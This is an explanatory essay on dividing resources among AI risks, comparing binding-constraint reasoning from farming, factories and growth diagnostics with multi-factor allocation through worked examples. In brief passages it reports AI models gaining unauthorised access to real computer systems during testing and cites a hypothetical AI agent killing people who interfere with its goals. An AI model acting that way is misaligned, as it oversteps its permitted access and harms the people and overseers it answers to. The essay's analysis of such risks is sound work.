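# Setting Priorities Across Many AI Risks: One Constraint or Several Factors

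## The choice among many AI risks

Setting priorities among AI risks means deciding how to divide limited resources among many possible harms from artificial intelligence. The resources may be money, staff, computing power or the attention of a few senior people. The harms range from biased hiring software to engineered pathogens to AI systems that escape human control. A risk area is a class of harm that people can work on separately. Engineers assigned to one risk area are unavailable to the others.

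Organisations commonly choose among AI risks in one of two ways. In the single-constraint approach, an organisation looks for the one thing that most limits the outcome and concentrates its effort there. For instance, a government might decide that a shortage of trained specialists holds back all safety work, and spend its whole budget on training more. In the multi-factor approach, an organisation assesses several risks or indicators (measured quantities that suggest how large or near a risk is) together and divides its effort or attention among them. The same government might instead score twenty risks and fund each according to its score.

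Looking for one constraint and weighing several factors can coexist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps, compares each step with and without the help of a language model, and proposes using the results to find the bottleneck in each type of attack and defend there. This is a search for a single constraint within one risk area. A defender who finds the bottleneck in five types of attack still has to divide the budget among them.

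### How long the list is

MIT's AI Risk Repository, a public database, gives an idea of how long the list of AI risks is. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; latest revision March 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifications. It sorts 1,506 of these (87%) into 24 subdomains grouped under seven domains. The rest lacked detail or did not meet its definition of a risk.

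The headline total overstates the number of separate dangers because the same danger appears in several frameworks under different names. The total also grows whenever the team adds frameworks. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The number of subdomains, 24, is more useful. The average framework covers eight of them and the broadest covers 20, so an organisation that copies its list from one published framework will typically miss two-thirds of the risk areas.

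The table below condenses the definitions in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

| Risk area | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | AI treats people worse because of race, gender or another sensitive trait. |
| Toxic content | AI exposes users to abusive, violent or illegal material. |
| Unequal performance | AI works less well for some groups than for others. |
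| Loss of privacy | AI leaks or infers sensitive personal information. |
| AI security vulnerabilities | Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI software or hardware. |
| False information | AI misleads people without anyone intending it. |
| Loss of shared reality | Personalised falsehoods leave people without common facts. |
| Disinformation and surveillance | States or groups use AI for propaganda, censorship or spying on a large scale. |
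| Cyberattacks and weapons | People use AI to write malware or develop weapons, including biological ones. |
| Fraud and manipulation | People use AI for scams, blackmail or impersonation. |
| Overreliance | Users trust or depend on AI where they should not. |
| Loss of human agency | People hand over so many decisions that they lose control of their own lives. |
| Power concentration | A few people or bodies gain extreme control through AI. |
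| Inequality and worse jobs | Automation removes or degrades work and widens economic gaps. |
| Devaluation of human effort | AI output undercuts human skill and creative work. |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. |
| Governance failure | Laws and oversight fall behind the technology. |
| Environmental harm | Data centres and chip-making consume energy and materials. |
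| Misalignment | AI pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users. |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI gains abilities, such as deception or cyber-offence, that could cause mass harm. |
| Lack of robustness | AI fails under conditions where people rely on it. |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can explain the AI's decisions, so errors go uncorrected. |
| AI welfare | People mistreat AI systems that may be sentient. |
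| Multi-agent risks | Interacting AI systems collude, clash or set off chains of failures. |

Loss of control, a phrase common in this field, is the extreme outcome of misalignment: people can no longer correct or stop the system.

These areas overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics and governance failure do harm mostly by making other risks on the list more likely, so adding them to a total that includes cyberattacks probably counts some of the same harm twice. The repository alone can't be used to rank the risks, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks affect one another.

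### Who chooses, and what they can move

People differ in what they can do about AI risks. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) match unsolved problems to the actors best placed to work on them, including developers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators.

A frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable models, can reallocate computing power ("compute") and staff, and change release dates. According to its share prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and an estimated two-thirds or more went to training, research and internal use. That category includes safety research but doesn't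 list it separately, and the company does not disclose how it decides the split.

A company that decides to give safety a larger share of its compute must still decide where to take that compute from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that is assumed to devote 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Extra safety compute can come from customers, who then get less service now, or from capability research, which delays better models. Once the push for capability ends, the compute it used becomes available for other uses. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers sacrifices less only if their share would exceed 63.5% after the push ends. Below that, taking it from capability research sacrifices less.

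Shifts in staff are easier to observe. Anthropic transferred around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) dates the start of the transfer to April, well before Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Because the engineers came from product work, the transfer may not have taken anyone away from other risk areas.

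A regulator can write and enforce rules, but it cannot reassign a company's engineers. It runs short of inspectors, legislative time and political goodwill. Its own budget matters less than it seems, because a rule can require companies to spend far more than the regulator ever will.

A larger budget does not by itself change a grant-maker's priorities. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025. Both programmes roughly doubled, so the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding stayed at about five and a half to one.

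A researcher has only a few decades to work and is trained in a particular field. Someone who divides a career among ten risk areas may never become good at any of them, so most people should probably specialise even if the field should cover many risks. A virologist can also reasonably work on preventing biological weapons attacks while believing that misalignment is the larger danger.

### Three meanings of "the one thing that matters"

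People who favour concentrating effort often say that one thing matters most, but this can mean at least three different things. Alignment, for example, means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Someone who says "alignment is what matters" may mean that misalignment is a dominant risk, one that outweighs the others so heavily that it should take nearly all the effort. They may instead mean that people who can do alignment research are the limiting input, the resource whose shortage holds back work on every risk. Or they may mean that alignment tests are the best single indicator of the overall danger. The first claim helps decide which risk to work on, the second which resource to acquire, and the third what to monitor.

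An invented foundation shows how these come apart. It funds work on misalignment, AI-made biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Suppose first that misalignment accounts for 90% of the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability). A little more money, staff or compute would each help work on it about equally. Misalignment also shows up in several unrelated tests, none of which can replace the others. Because misalignment is the dominant risk, the foundation should examine it closely. But there is no limiting input and no single indicator, so the foundation has no reason to buy only compute or to run only one test.

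Now suppose the three risks are equally large and rise and fall independently, and every team has unspent money and idle machines because none can hire experienced staff. Experienced staff are then the limiting input, so a training programme might be the best grant available, even though no risk dominates and no single measurement would warn of all three.

In another variation, the risks are still equal, but the alignment teams lack compute, the biosecurity teams lack money and the cyber teams lack staff. All three risks grow with the general ability of the newest models, so one good test of general ability tracks all three. The foundation can therefore spend less on monitoring, but it still has to fund three areas and provide something different to each.

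It is easy to mistake one claim for another in real statements too. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that future demand for AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". That is a limiting-input claim about the growth of the AI business. It may well be right, but safety research could still be short of something else. A government also couldn't use it to determine which risk is largest, or whether counting chips would give the best warning of that risk.

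AI laboratories' plans do not always single out one priority. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* names four areas where the company needs to improve quickly: security against theft or sabotage of its models, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and policy. All four could deserve attention even if one of the underlying risks were far larger than the others.

### What the next pound buys

A decision should depend on marginal value, the good done by the next unit of effort. For a constraint, the equivalent is the shadow price, the gain from relaxing the constraint by one small unit. The size of a problem is a poor guide to marginal value, and a larger problem can have a lower one, as in this example with invented figures.

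| | Cyberattacks | Multi-agent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £100 billion | £10 billion |
| Money already committed | £2 billion | £5 million |
| Cut in expected loss from the next £1 million | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Loss avoided by that £1 million | £1 million | £10 million |

Cyberattacks are ten times as large a problem as multi-agent failures, but the next million pounds does ten times as much good if spent on multi-agent failures. This is because the obvious defences against cyberattacks are already funded, while the cheap early work on multi-agent failures has not yet been done.

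The advantage disappears as funding grows. Suppose the benefit of a further million is inversely proportional to the money already in the field. Once multi-agent work has £50 million, its next million avoids only £1 million of losses, the same as for cyberattacks. Roughly the first £45 million of new money should therefore go to the smaller problem, and after that, money for the larger one is equally worthwhile. Cyberattack work would still have forty times as much money at that point, so this does not imply that small problems should get most of the spending.

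Allocating effort in proportion to expected harm, a well-known rule of thumb, gives a different answer. Saeri and colleagues describe this as the advice of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. The rule would split the existing £2,005 million ten to one between cyberattacks and multi-agent failures, giving the latter about £182 million. That moves money in the right direction but too far, because at £182 million, another pound spent on multi-agent failures would do about a quarter of the good it would do against cyberattacks. The rule's advantage is that it needs only an estimate of each harm. A marginal comparison also needs an estimate of what effort achieves, and nobody has a good one for most AI risks.

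Philanthropists often estimate marginal value by multiplying a problem's size, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve, and the increase has to be a percentage for the multiplication to work. One per cent more money would remove 0.02% of the expected loss from cyberattacks and 0.005% of the loss from multi-agent failures, so multi-agent failures are a quarter as tractable. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives, and multi-agent failures are 400 times more neglected. They are also a tenth the size, so dividing 400 by four and then by ten gives the tenfold advantage in the table.

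Coefficient Giving describes its aim as progress on "the most important and neglected problems", which leaves out tractability, the hardest factor to estimate. This omission can mislead. A problem may receive little money because earlier attempts failed, or because nothing useful happens until a field has its first £20 million.

A problem is not necessarily neglected just because few people list it. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in 7% of the frameworks they reviewed and AI welfare in 3%, which suggests that both receive little attention. To judge whether either is a good use of more money, a funder would also need to know how much the people already working on it spend and what they would do with more.

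## What it means for one constraint to be binding

A constraint binds if relaxing it slightly, with everything else unchanged, would improve the outcome. The improvement per unit of relaxation is called the constraint's shadow price, and it is zero when the constraint doesn't bind, however bad the shortage looks from outside. For example, a research team whose machines sit idle half the week gains nothing from more machines, even if it owns far fewer than its rivals.

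The idea comes from farming. Carl Sprengel, a German agronomist, described it in the 1820s, and the chemist Justus von Liebig later made it famous as the law of the minimum: a crop's growth is limited by the nutrient in shortest supply relative to the crop's needs. Suppose a field holds enough nitrogen for eight tonnes of wheat, enough phosphorus for five and enough potassium for nine. It will produce five tonnes, and adding nitrogen won't increase that. Weighing the nutrients in the soil isn't enough to identify the limiting one, because wheat needs much less phosphorus than nitrogen. A field can contain less phosphorus than nitrogen and still run out of nitrogen first.

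### A production line

Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist turned management adviser, brought similar reasoning to factories in *The Goal* (1984), a novel he wrote with Jeff Cox. According to his theory of constraints, the slowest stage sets the output of the whole factory, so managers should concentrate on that stage.

Take an invented workshop that makes bicycle frames and earns £40 on each. Workers cut every frame, weld it and then paint it.

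| Stage | Frames it can handle per day | Extra sales if it could handle one more | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 100 | 0 | £0 |
| Welding | 60 | 1 | £40 |
| Painting | 80 | 0 | £0 |

The workshop sells 60 frames a day. Painting is as essential as welding, since nobody buys an unpainted frame, but an extra painter would have nothing to paint.

Goldratt's method has five steps, which Pareto School, a website about business methods, lists in this order. The workshop could follow them like this:

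1. **Identify the bottleneck.** Cut frames pile up in front of the welders while the painters wait for work.
2. **Exploit it**, meaning get the most from it as it stands. The welders start taking lunch in turns so that their equipment never stops, and welding rises from 60 frames a day to 66.
3. **Subordinate everything else to it.** The cutters slow down to 66 frames a day. At full speed they would add 34 frames to the pile every day.
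4. **Elevate it**, meaning pay to expand it. The workshop buys equipment that can weld another 40 frames a day, for a total of 106.
5. **Go back and find the next bottleneck.** The workshop now sells only 80 frames a day, because that is all it can paint.

The last step stops the manager from buying more welding equipment out of habit, when the workshop has already bought too much. A manager who multiplied 40 frames by £40 would have expected the new equipment to bring in £1,600 a day, but it brings in £560, because only 14 of the 40 frames get painted. A shadow price applies only to small changes and can suddenly drop to zero.

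A shadow price also doesn't include the cost of relaxing the constraint. If renting the equipment cost £50 for each extra frame, the workshop would be better off keeping its bottleneck.

### From a workshop to an economy

A factory manager can often find the bottleneck by looking for a pile of half-finished goods. Someone trying to improve a whole economy, or to reduce several AI risks, has no such pile to look for, and relieving one shortage may make another problem worse. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) addressed both difficulties in *Growth Diagnostics*, which they wrote for governments of developing countries. These governments often received long lists of recommended reforms but had few officials and little political goodwill to carry them out.

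A distortion is anything that makes an activity worth more or less to the people doing it than to society. Examples include a tax on investment and the ease of copying a good business idea. The first person to try the idea bears the cost but shares the profit with those who copy it, so too few people try new ideas.

Their equation for the effect of a single distortion, in slightly simplified notation, is:

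du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ × ∂(sᵢ − pᵢ)/∂τⱼ

Here u is the welfare of an average person and τⱼ is the size of distortion j. The left side is the change in welfare when distortion j grows slightly, so a reform that shrinks it slightly changes welfare by the same amount in the opposite direction. λⱼ is the distortion's shadow price, the direct gain from shrinking it by one unit. The sum covers side effects on other distorted activities, where sᵢ is the value to society of a little more of activity i and pᵢ is its value to the people doing it. The sum adds the changes in the gap between sᵢ and pᵢ, each weighted by that activity's shadow price.

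One of the paper's illustrations has two tariffs (taxes on imports), one on a material and one on a product made from it. Suppose the material is steel, the product is cars, and cutting the steel tariff by one point brings a direct gain of £5 million, because the country can import steel for less than it costs to make at home. Cheaper steel also leads domestic carmakers to build 300 more cars. The car tariff lets them profitably sell cars that each cost the country £10,000 more than imported ones, so the extra cars waste £3 million. The equation gives −5 + 3 = −2, so raising the steel tariff by a point would lose £2 million and cutting it by a point would gain £2 million. If each domestic car cost the country £20,000 more than an imported one, the waste would be £6 million, and cutting the steel tariff would leave the country £1 million worse off.

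The λ in this equation therefore leaves out the side effects, whereas the £40 in the workshop was the whole gain from one more unit of welding.

### Five ways to choose reforms

Hausmann and colleagues use the equation to compare five strategies for a government that faces many distortions.

The government could remove all the distortions at once. Every shadow price would fall to zero, the side effects would disappear and welfare would certainly rise. But the government would have to know every distortion and be able to abolish it completely. Hausmann and colleagues call this strategy "technically correct, but practically impossible".

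It could instead carry out whatever reforms are feasible, which they considered the usual practice in 2005. This assumes that every reform helps and that more reforms help more. The steel tariff shows why neither assumption is safe.

A more careful government might favour reforms with good side effects and avoid those with bad ones. Economists call this second-best reform because it accepts that some distortions will remain. Hausmann and colleagues do not dispute the logic, but they reject the strategy because economists can rarely predict the side effects and mostly discover them afterwards.

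Starting with the largest distortions is simpler. The government cuts the biggest down to the size of the next biggest, then cuts both, and so on. This too requires a complete list, and some distortions, such as the copying of business ideas, don't appear in any tax code. The largest distortion may also do little harm. A country might tax foreign borrowing heavily and still gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax, because few people there want to invest. Cutting that tax first would be the same mistake as funding work on the largest AI risk without asking what the next million pounds would achieve.

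Hausmann and colleagues recommend the remaining strategy, starting with the most binding constraint, which is the distortion with the largest λ. They argue that side effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain. If cutting the steel tariff gained £50 million directly, £3 million or £6 million of waste in the car industry would hardly matter. And if λⱼ is the largest shadow price, all the others in the sum are smaller.

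This is a good rule of thumb, but it can fail. Twenty small side effects can outweigh one large gain. If the top ten shadow prices are close together, the ranking gives little guidance, and small errors in the estimates could change it. Concentrating on one constraint makes most sense when its shadow price is far above the rest. Hausmann and colleagues recommend the rule specifically for people who can't list every distortion or work out the side effects. A government that could do both would sometimes choose differently.

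### Diagnosing Brazil and El Salvador

Hausmann and colleagues look for the most binding constraint by working down a tree of questions. They first ask whether investment is low because projects earn little, because investors can't keep what they earn, or because borrowing is expensive. Each answer leads to narrower questions.

Brazil and El Salvador both reformed extensively in the 1990s and then grew slowly. Both saved little (18.7% of GDP in Brazil and 15.6% in El Salvador), and workers in both countries had little schooling. An adviser working from a checklist would have told both countries to increase saving and schooling.

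But savings were expensive only in Brazil. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was over 30% after inflation, and its foreign debt was 460% of its annual exports. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had so much spare money that they lent to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment barely changed. The wage premium for educated workers was also very large in Brazil but below average in El Salvador.

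Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a shortage of savings was holding Brazil back. In El Salvador they ruled out high taxes, economic instability, weak property rights and poor infrastructure, and decided that the country lacked profitable new things to invest in.

This kind of elimination works only if the list of candidates includes the real constraint. The El Salvador diagnosis has some later support. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American government aid agency, did its own *Constraints Analysis*, which lists low productivity in industries that compete internationally among the country's binding constraints. The Brazil diagnosis was more controversial. Hausmann and colleagues acknowledge that the World Bank had studied Brazil in 2002 and recommended improving the climate for investment, but they thought this would mainly increase demand for savings that the country didn't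 have.

### Four tests for a binding constraint

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, set out how to make such a diagnosis persuasive. They called the paper a "Mindbook" because they meant it as a guide to thinking about the problem, rather than a manual. The aid agency uses four tests from it. Suppose an analyst suspects that electricity is holding back a country's economy:

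- **A high shadow price.** Firms pay a lot for electricity. If power were plentiful relative to demand, they would have no reason to.
- **A response when the constraint moves.** Investment rises after a new power station opens and falls when a drought empties the hydroelectric dams.
- **Attempts to get round it.** Firms run diesel generators, even though this costs them more than power from the grid.
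- **Better survival of those who need it least.** Workshops with hand tools do well, while the country has no aluminium smelters, which use enormous amounts of electricity.

Hausmann illustrates the last test with the Sahara, in an example quoted in the World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Many of the animals that thrive in the desert are camels and very few are hippopotamuses, which suggests that water is the constraint.

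All four tests are meant to distinguish a real shortage from a lack of demand. The Millennium Challenge Corporation gives the example of a country where firms borrow little. The banks may have no money to lend, or the firms may see nothing worth borrowing for because the roads are bad. Subsidised loans would help in the first case and do little in the second.

Each test can mislead if used alone. Electricity may be expensive because of a monopoly, and the smelters may be missing because there is no port. Education levels change so slowly that analysts can seldom see growth respond to them. The agency therefore requires clear and consistent evidence before it calls a constraint binding, and has other specialists review the findings. The tests are even harder to apply to AI safety, because some things that people say are scarce, such as political will, have no market price.

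An analyst can also measure the wrong thing. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* describes how average schooling in developing countries rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but incomes, on average, did not rise with it. By 2005 Thailand had only reached the level of schooling that Ghana had in 2000, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghana's had stagnated. A lack of skills may not have been what held growth back, or schools may not have been producing skills. In six of ten countries surveyed, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. The two explanations call for different policies, and data on years of schooling can't distinguish them.

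### When the constraint moves

An obvious objection to concentrating on one constraint is that the choice becomes outdated once that constraint is relieved. After the workshop got new welding equipment, painting became the bottleneck. Hausmann and colleagues describe a far more expensive case.

The Dominican Republic made modest reforms in the early 1990s and then grew fast for a decade. It had weak institutions, but tourist resorts could hire their own guards and export factories operated under special rules. Tourism income rose from $0.7 billion in 1991 to $2.5 billion in 2000. The banks also grew quickly and had enough political influence to block regulation. In September 2001 the tourists stopped coming, and a fraud in the banking system came to light. The government took on bank losses worth more than 20% of GDP. Between January 2003 and June 2004 the currency lost almost two-thirds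 of its value against the dollar. Weak institutions had mattered little when the economy was small and built around resorts, but they became a tighter constraint as it grew.

The usual approach is to look for the next constraint once one has been removed, as in Goldratt's fifth step. Rodrik (2010) writes in *Diagnostics before Prescription* that successful countries identify and remove their most binding constraints one after another.

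Working on one constraint at a time works if the next one becomes visible before it does serious damage. A workshop manager who is slow to notice a queue for painting loses a few days' sales. The Dominican government learned from a financial crisis how weak its bank supervision was. Where the harm would be irreversible, as with some AI risks, it makes sense to put a little effort into the likely next constraint while most still goes to the present one. People who have specialised in one problem can't switch quickly to another, so some need to start early.

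### When a reform backfires

A reform's side effects can also outweigh its benefits. Brazil could have cut taxes to encourage investment. Hausmann and colleagues warn that this might have reduced the government's savings, in a country where savings were already the binding constraint. The tax cut could therefore have slowed growth, even though it would look good on any checklist of reforms.

This example supports looking for the binding constraint first, but relaxing the right constraint can backfire too. Hausmann and colleagues describe a government that restricts foreign borrowing. Lifting the restriction would normally help, but if households and firms already care too little about the future, they may borrow so much that the country ends up poorer.

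Rodrik treats choosing a remedy as a separate step from identifying the constraint. Chile, South Korea and China all faced the same constraint, which was that they were too closed to trade. Chile lowered its import barriers, South Korea subsidised exports and China set up free-trade zones, and these remedies had different side effects.

The same applies to AI. Suppose outside researchers can't check laboratories' safety claims because they lack information about how the models behave. Making laboratories publish the results of every test for dangerous capabilities would relax that constraint, but it would also show attackers what the models can do. Giving the results only to vetted researchers might avoid most of the harm.

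### When several constraints bind together

Suppose the bicycle workshop had expanded welding to exactly 80 frames a day, the same as painting. Expanding either stage alone would add nothing, but expanding both by one frame a day would raise output by one frame a day. By the definition at the start of this section, the two constraints bind only as a pair. A manager who tested each stage separately would wrongly conclude that neither was worth improving.

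Ecologists call this co-limitation and have studied how often it happens in nature. In *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, Harpole and colleagues (2011) gathered 641 experiments on plants and algae in fresh water, in the sea and on land. All had a factorial design, meaning researchers added nitrogen alone, phosphorus alone and both together, and compared the results with untreated samples. The table uses invented figures to show how different kinds of limitation would look in such an experiment.

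| What limits growth | Nothing added | Nitrogen added | Phosphorus added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen only | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Nitrogen first, then phosphorus | 100 | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| The two in combination | 100 | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Each separately | 100 | 130 | 130 | 160 |

Harpole and colleagues counted only the last two patterns as strict co-limitation and found one or the other in 28% of the experiments, or about 180. In more than half of the experiments, the two nutrients were synergistic in some way, meaning roughly that adding both had a larger effect than expected from their separate effects.

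These results are weaker evidence against Liebig's law than they seem. If nitrogen runs out first and phosphorus soon afterwards, the law predicts the second row of the table. Each experiment also measured a whole community, in which some species may have been short of nitrogen and others of phosphorus. The community would then respond to both nutrients even if the law held for every plant.

A set of AI risks could behave like such a community. In the last version of the foundation example, each group of teams had its own bottleneck, so no single resource would have helped them all.

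People who favour the single-constraint approach can reply that two constraints that bind together should count as one package. That's reasonable, but somebody first has to find out which two bind together. Ten possible constraints make 45 pairs, and nobody can run a controlled experiment on each pair in an economy or in AI policy.

### Growth diagnostics in use

Aid agencies began using the method before the original paper had appeared in print, and Rodrik found the speed of adoption "at times frightening". He thinks the evidence rarely settles which constraint is most binding, but can often reduce a long list of problems to a short one.

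Even an organisation committed to finding the binding constraint, such as the Millennium Challenge Corporation, normally ends up with several. Its *Guidelines for Conducting a Constraints Analysis* (2009) recommend reporting the two to four most important binding constraints, and the agency says that its analyses usually find two or three. Its published summary table covers 30 country programmes and marks 100 constraints by category, a little over three per programme.

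Some development economists doubt that the short lists mean much. Felipe and Usui (2008) warn in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, an Asian Development Bank working paper, that applying the method indiscriminately can lead to misguided conclusions. In *Getting Out of the Rut*, Leipziger and Zagha, writing as World Bank officials, find the framework appealing but call the underlying advice "easier said than done". A blog post that the Inter-American Development Bank republished from the Asian Development Bank goes further, arguing that the method seldom produces priorities because analysts can present almost any problem in a developing country as a major constraint.

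The agency's table partly supports this criticism. Analysts found governance to be a binding constraint in 20 of the 30 programmes, but that category covers regulation, the rule of law and political stability, so it gives a government little guidance on what to do. However, they named access to finance in only two. Access to finance is a common complaint, so it would probably have appeared more often if the method could justify any conclusion.

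The blog post recommends something closer to the multi-factor approach. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, compares its members every year on a standard set of indicators, so it can track how each country changes over time, which a one-off diagnosis can't do. Even so, the OECD uses the comparison to start discussions about two or three key constraints in each country.

The best evidence on how growth diagnostics affects spending comes from *Are growth diagnostics biased against the poor?* (Bhatt, 2022). The Millennium Challenge Corporation had signed nearly 20 agreements before it adopted the method in 2007, so Bhatt could compare earlier and later ones. The agency moved away from rural programmes that covered many sectors in very poor regions. It shifted towards fewer sectors in cities and put more emphasis on reforming policies and institutions. Bhatt attributes much of the change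 to the method. The study doesn't establish whether the countries grew faster as a result.

The shift makes sense because the analysts searched for whatever most limited economic growth, which may not be what most keeps poor people poor. Bhatt recommends searching instead for constraints on growth that benefits the poor. AI funders face a similar choice, because what most limits the number of safety papers could easily differ from what most limits the reduction of harm.

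## How separate risks combine into a total

The best way to set priorities among AI risks depends on how the risks and safeguards combine. Sometimes a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, just as wheat stops growing when one nutrient runs out, because no other nutrient can replace it. In other cases, several defences all have to fail first.

### When any one catastrophe is enough

Suppose three catastrophes could each end civilisation this century, with probabilities of 20%, 5% and 5%. Suppose also that they are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one makes the others neither more nor less likely. Civilisation survives only if it avoids all three, so the probability of survival is the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

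S = (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.722

| Change | Probability of survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | |
| Halve the large risk | 0.812 | 0.090 |
| Halve one small risk | 0.741 | 0.019 |
| Remove both small risks completely | 0.800 | 0.078 |

Halving the large risk does more good than removing both small ones. Halving a small risk achieves about 21% as much as halving the large one, so it should come first only if it costs less than about 21% as much.

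The advantage of working on the large risk shrinks as that risk falls. Once it has fallen to 10%, halving a small risk achieves 47% as much as halving the large one again. At 5%, halving any of the three risks achieves the same reduction in total risk.

The value of cutting a risk also depends on the chance of surviving the others. Cutting the large risk by one percentage point raises the probability of survival by 0.90 points, but cutting a small risk by one point raises it by only 0.76, because civilisation might avoid the small catastrophe and still not survive the large one. In an online discussion, the philosopher Adam Elga describes a similar case where cutting a 20% risk is worth about 24% more than an equal cut to another risk. He considers the effect modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

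Removing one risk makes removing the other more valuable, especially when both risks are high. If two independent risks are 90% each, the probability of survival is 1%. Removing one raises it to 10%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%. Someone who evaluated each risk-removal project separately would expect a gain of only nine percentage points from either, and might reject both.

All these sums treat survival as the only outcome that matters. According to the EA Forum's *Total existential risk*, a reference page on an effective altruism discussion site, such comparisons assume that existential risks differ in probability but not in severity. That is reasonable for catastrophes that end civilisation, but not for fraud or discrimination, because the same society can suffer several of these harms and the losses add up.

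Costs can interact too. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. For example, if ten projects each cost 15% of national income and brought benefits worth 20%, each would look worthwhile alone, but together they would cost 150% of national income.

### When every layer has to fail

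Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a threat must break through before it kills everyone. Prevention stops the catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given threat is:

p = c × g × e

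Here c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention. If it does, g is the probability that it also gets past response, and e is the probability that it then gets past resilience.

For an engineered virus with invented values of 10% for c, 50% for g and 2% for e, the probability of extinction is their product, 0.1%. Halving any one of these values halves that probability to 0.05%, so the same proportional cut has the same effect in every layer.

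Equal cuts in percentage points can reduce the probability of extinction by different amounts. Cutting g from 50% to 49% reduces it by a fiftieth, while cutting e from 2% to 1% halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times.

The weakest layer is often not the best one to work on, because a failure probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, nobody could do much to keep the damage local. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend nothing on response and would work on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

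They conclude that a large budget should usually cover all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer soon run out. A small budget may run out first, in which case it makes sense to strengthen only one layer.

The same reasoning can favour concentration even with a large budget. One of their examples is an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. The harm might grow in one enormous step, leaving little chance to respond. An agent trying to kill everyone could also anticipate the survivors' plans. If g and e were both close to 100% and hard to reduce, nearly all the money should go to prevention.

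### Two approaches on one scale

Economists have a formula that covers both the law of the minimum and a simple average, along with everything in between. They call it the constant-elasticity formula, because it assumes that inputs can replace one another equally easily at every level of output. Applied to safeguards, it is:

V = (Σ aᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

V is the overall protection and xᵢ is the strength of safeguard i, from 0 to 1. The weights aᵢ sum to one and represent how much each safeguard matters. The number ρ (rho) determines how far a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. At ρ = 1 the formula gives a weighted average. As ρ approaches 0 it gives a geometric mean, which for three equally weighted safeguards is the cube root of their product. As ρ goes to minus infinity it gives the minimum, which is the strength of the weakest safeguard.

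The table shows three equally weighted safeguards with strengths of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

| ρ | V becomes | Overall protection now | After raising the weak safeguard to 0.3 | After raising one strong safeguard to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Near 0 | Geometric mean | 0.504 | 0.577 | 0.524 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

Each row could describe a real security problem. The average fits a company that keeps a third of its secrets in each of three databases. If the safeguards' strengths are the chances of keeping each database safe, the company expects to keep 60% of its secrets. The geometric mean fits a company that faces three independent attacks, any one of which would ruin it if it succeeded. The company's chance of surviving is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.128, and the cube root of that is 0.504. The minimum fits a vault with three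 doors and a thief who knows which lock is weakest.

The single-constraint approach suits the vault, where better locks on the two strong doors would not reduce the total risk and so have a shadow price of zero. No safeguard is a bottleneck for the databases, so the company should use the multi-factor approach there and compare the costs and benefits of improving each one.

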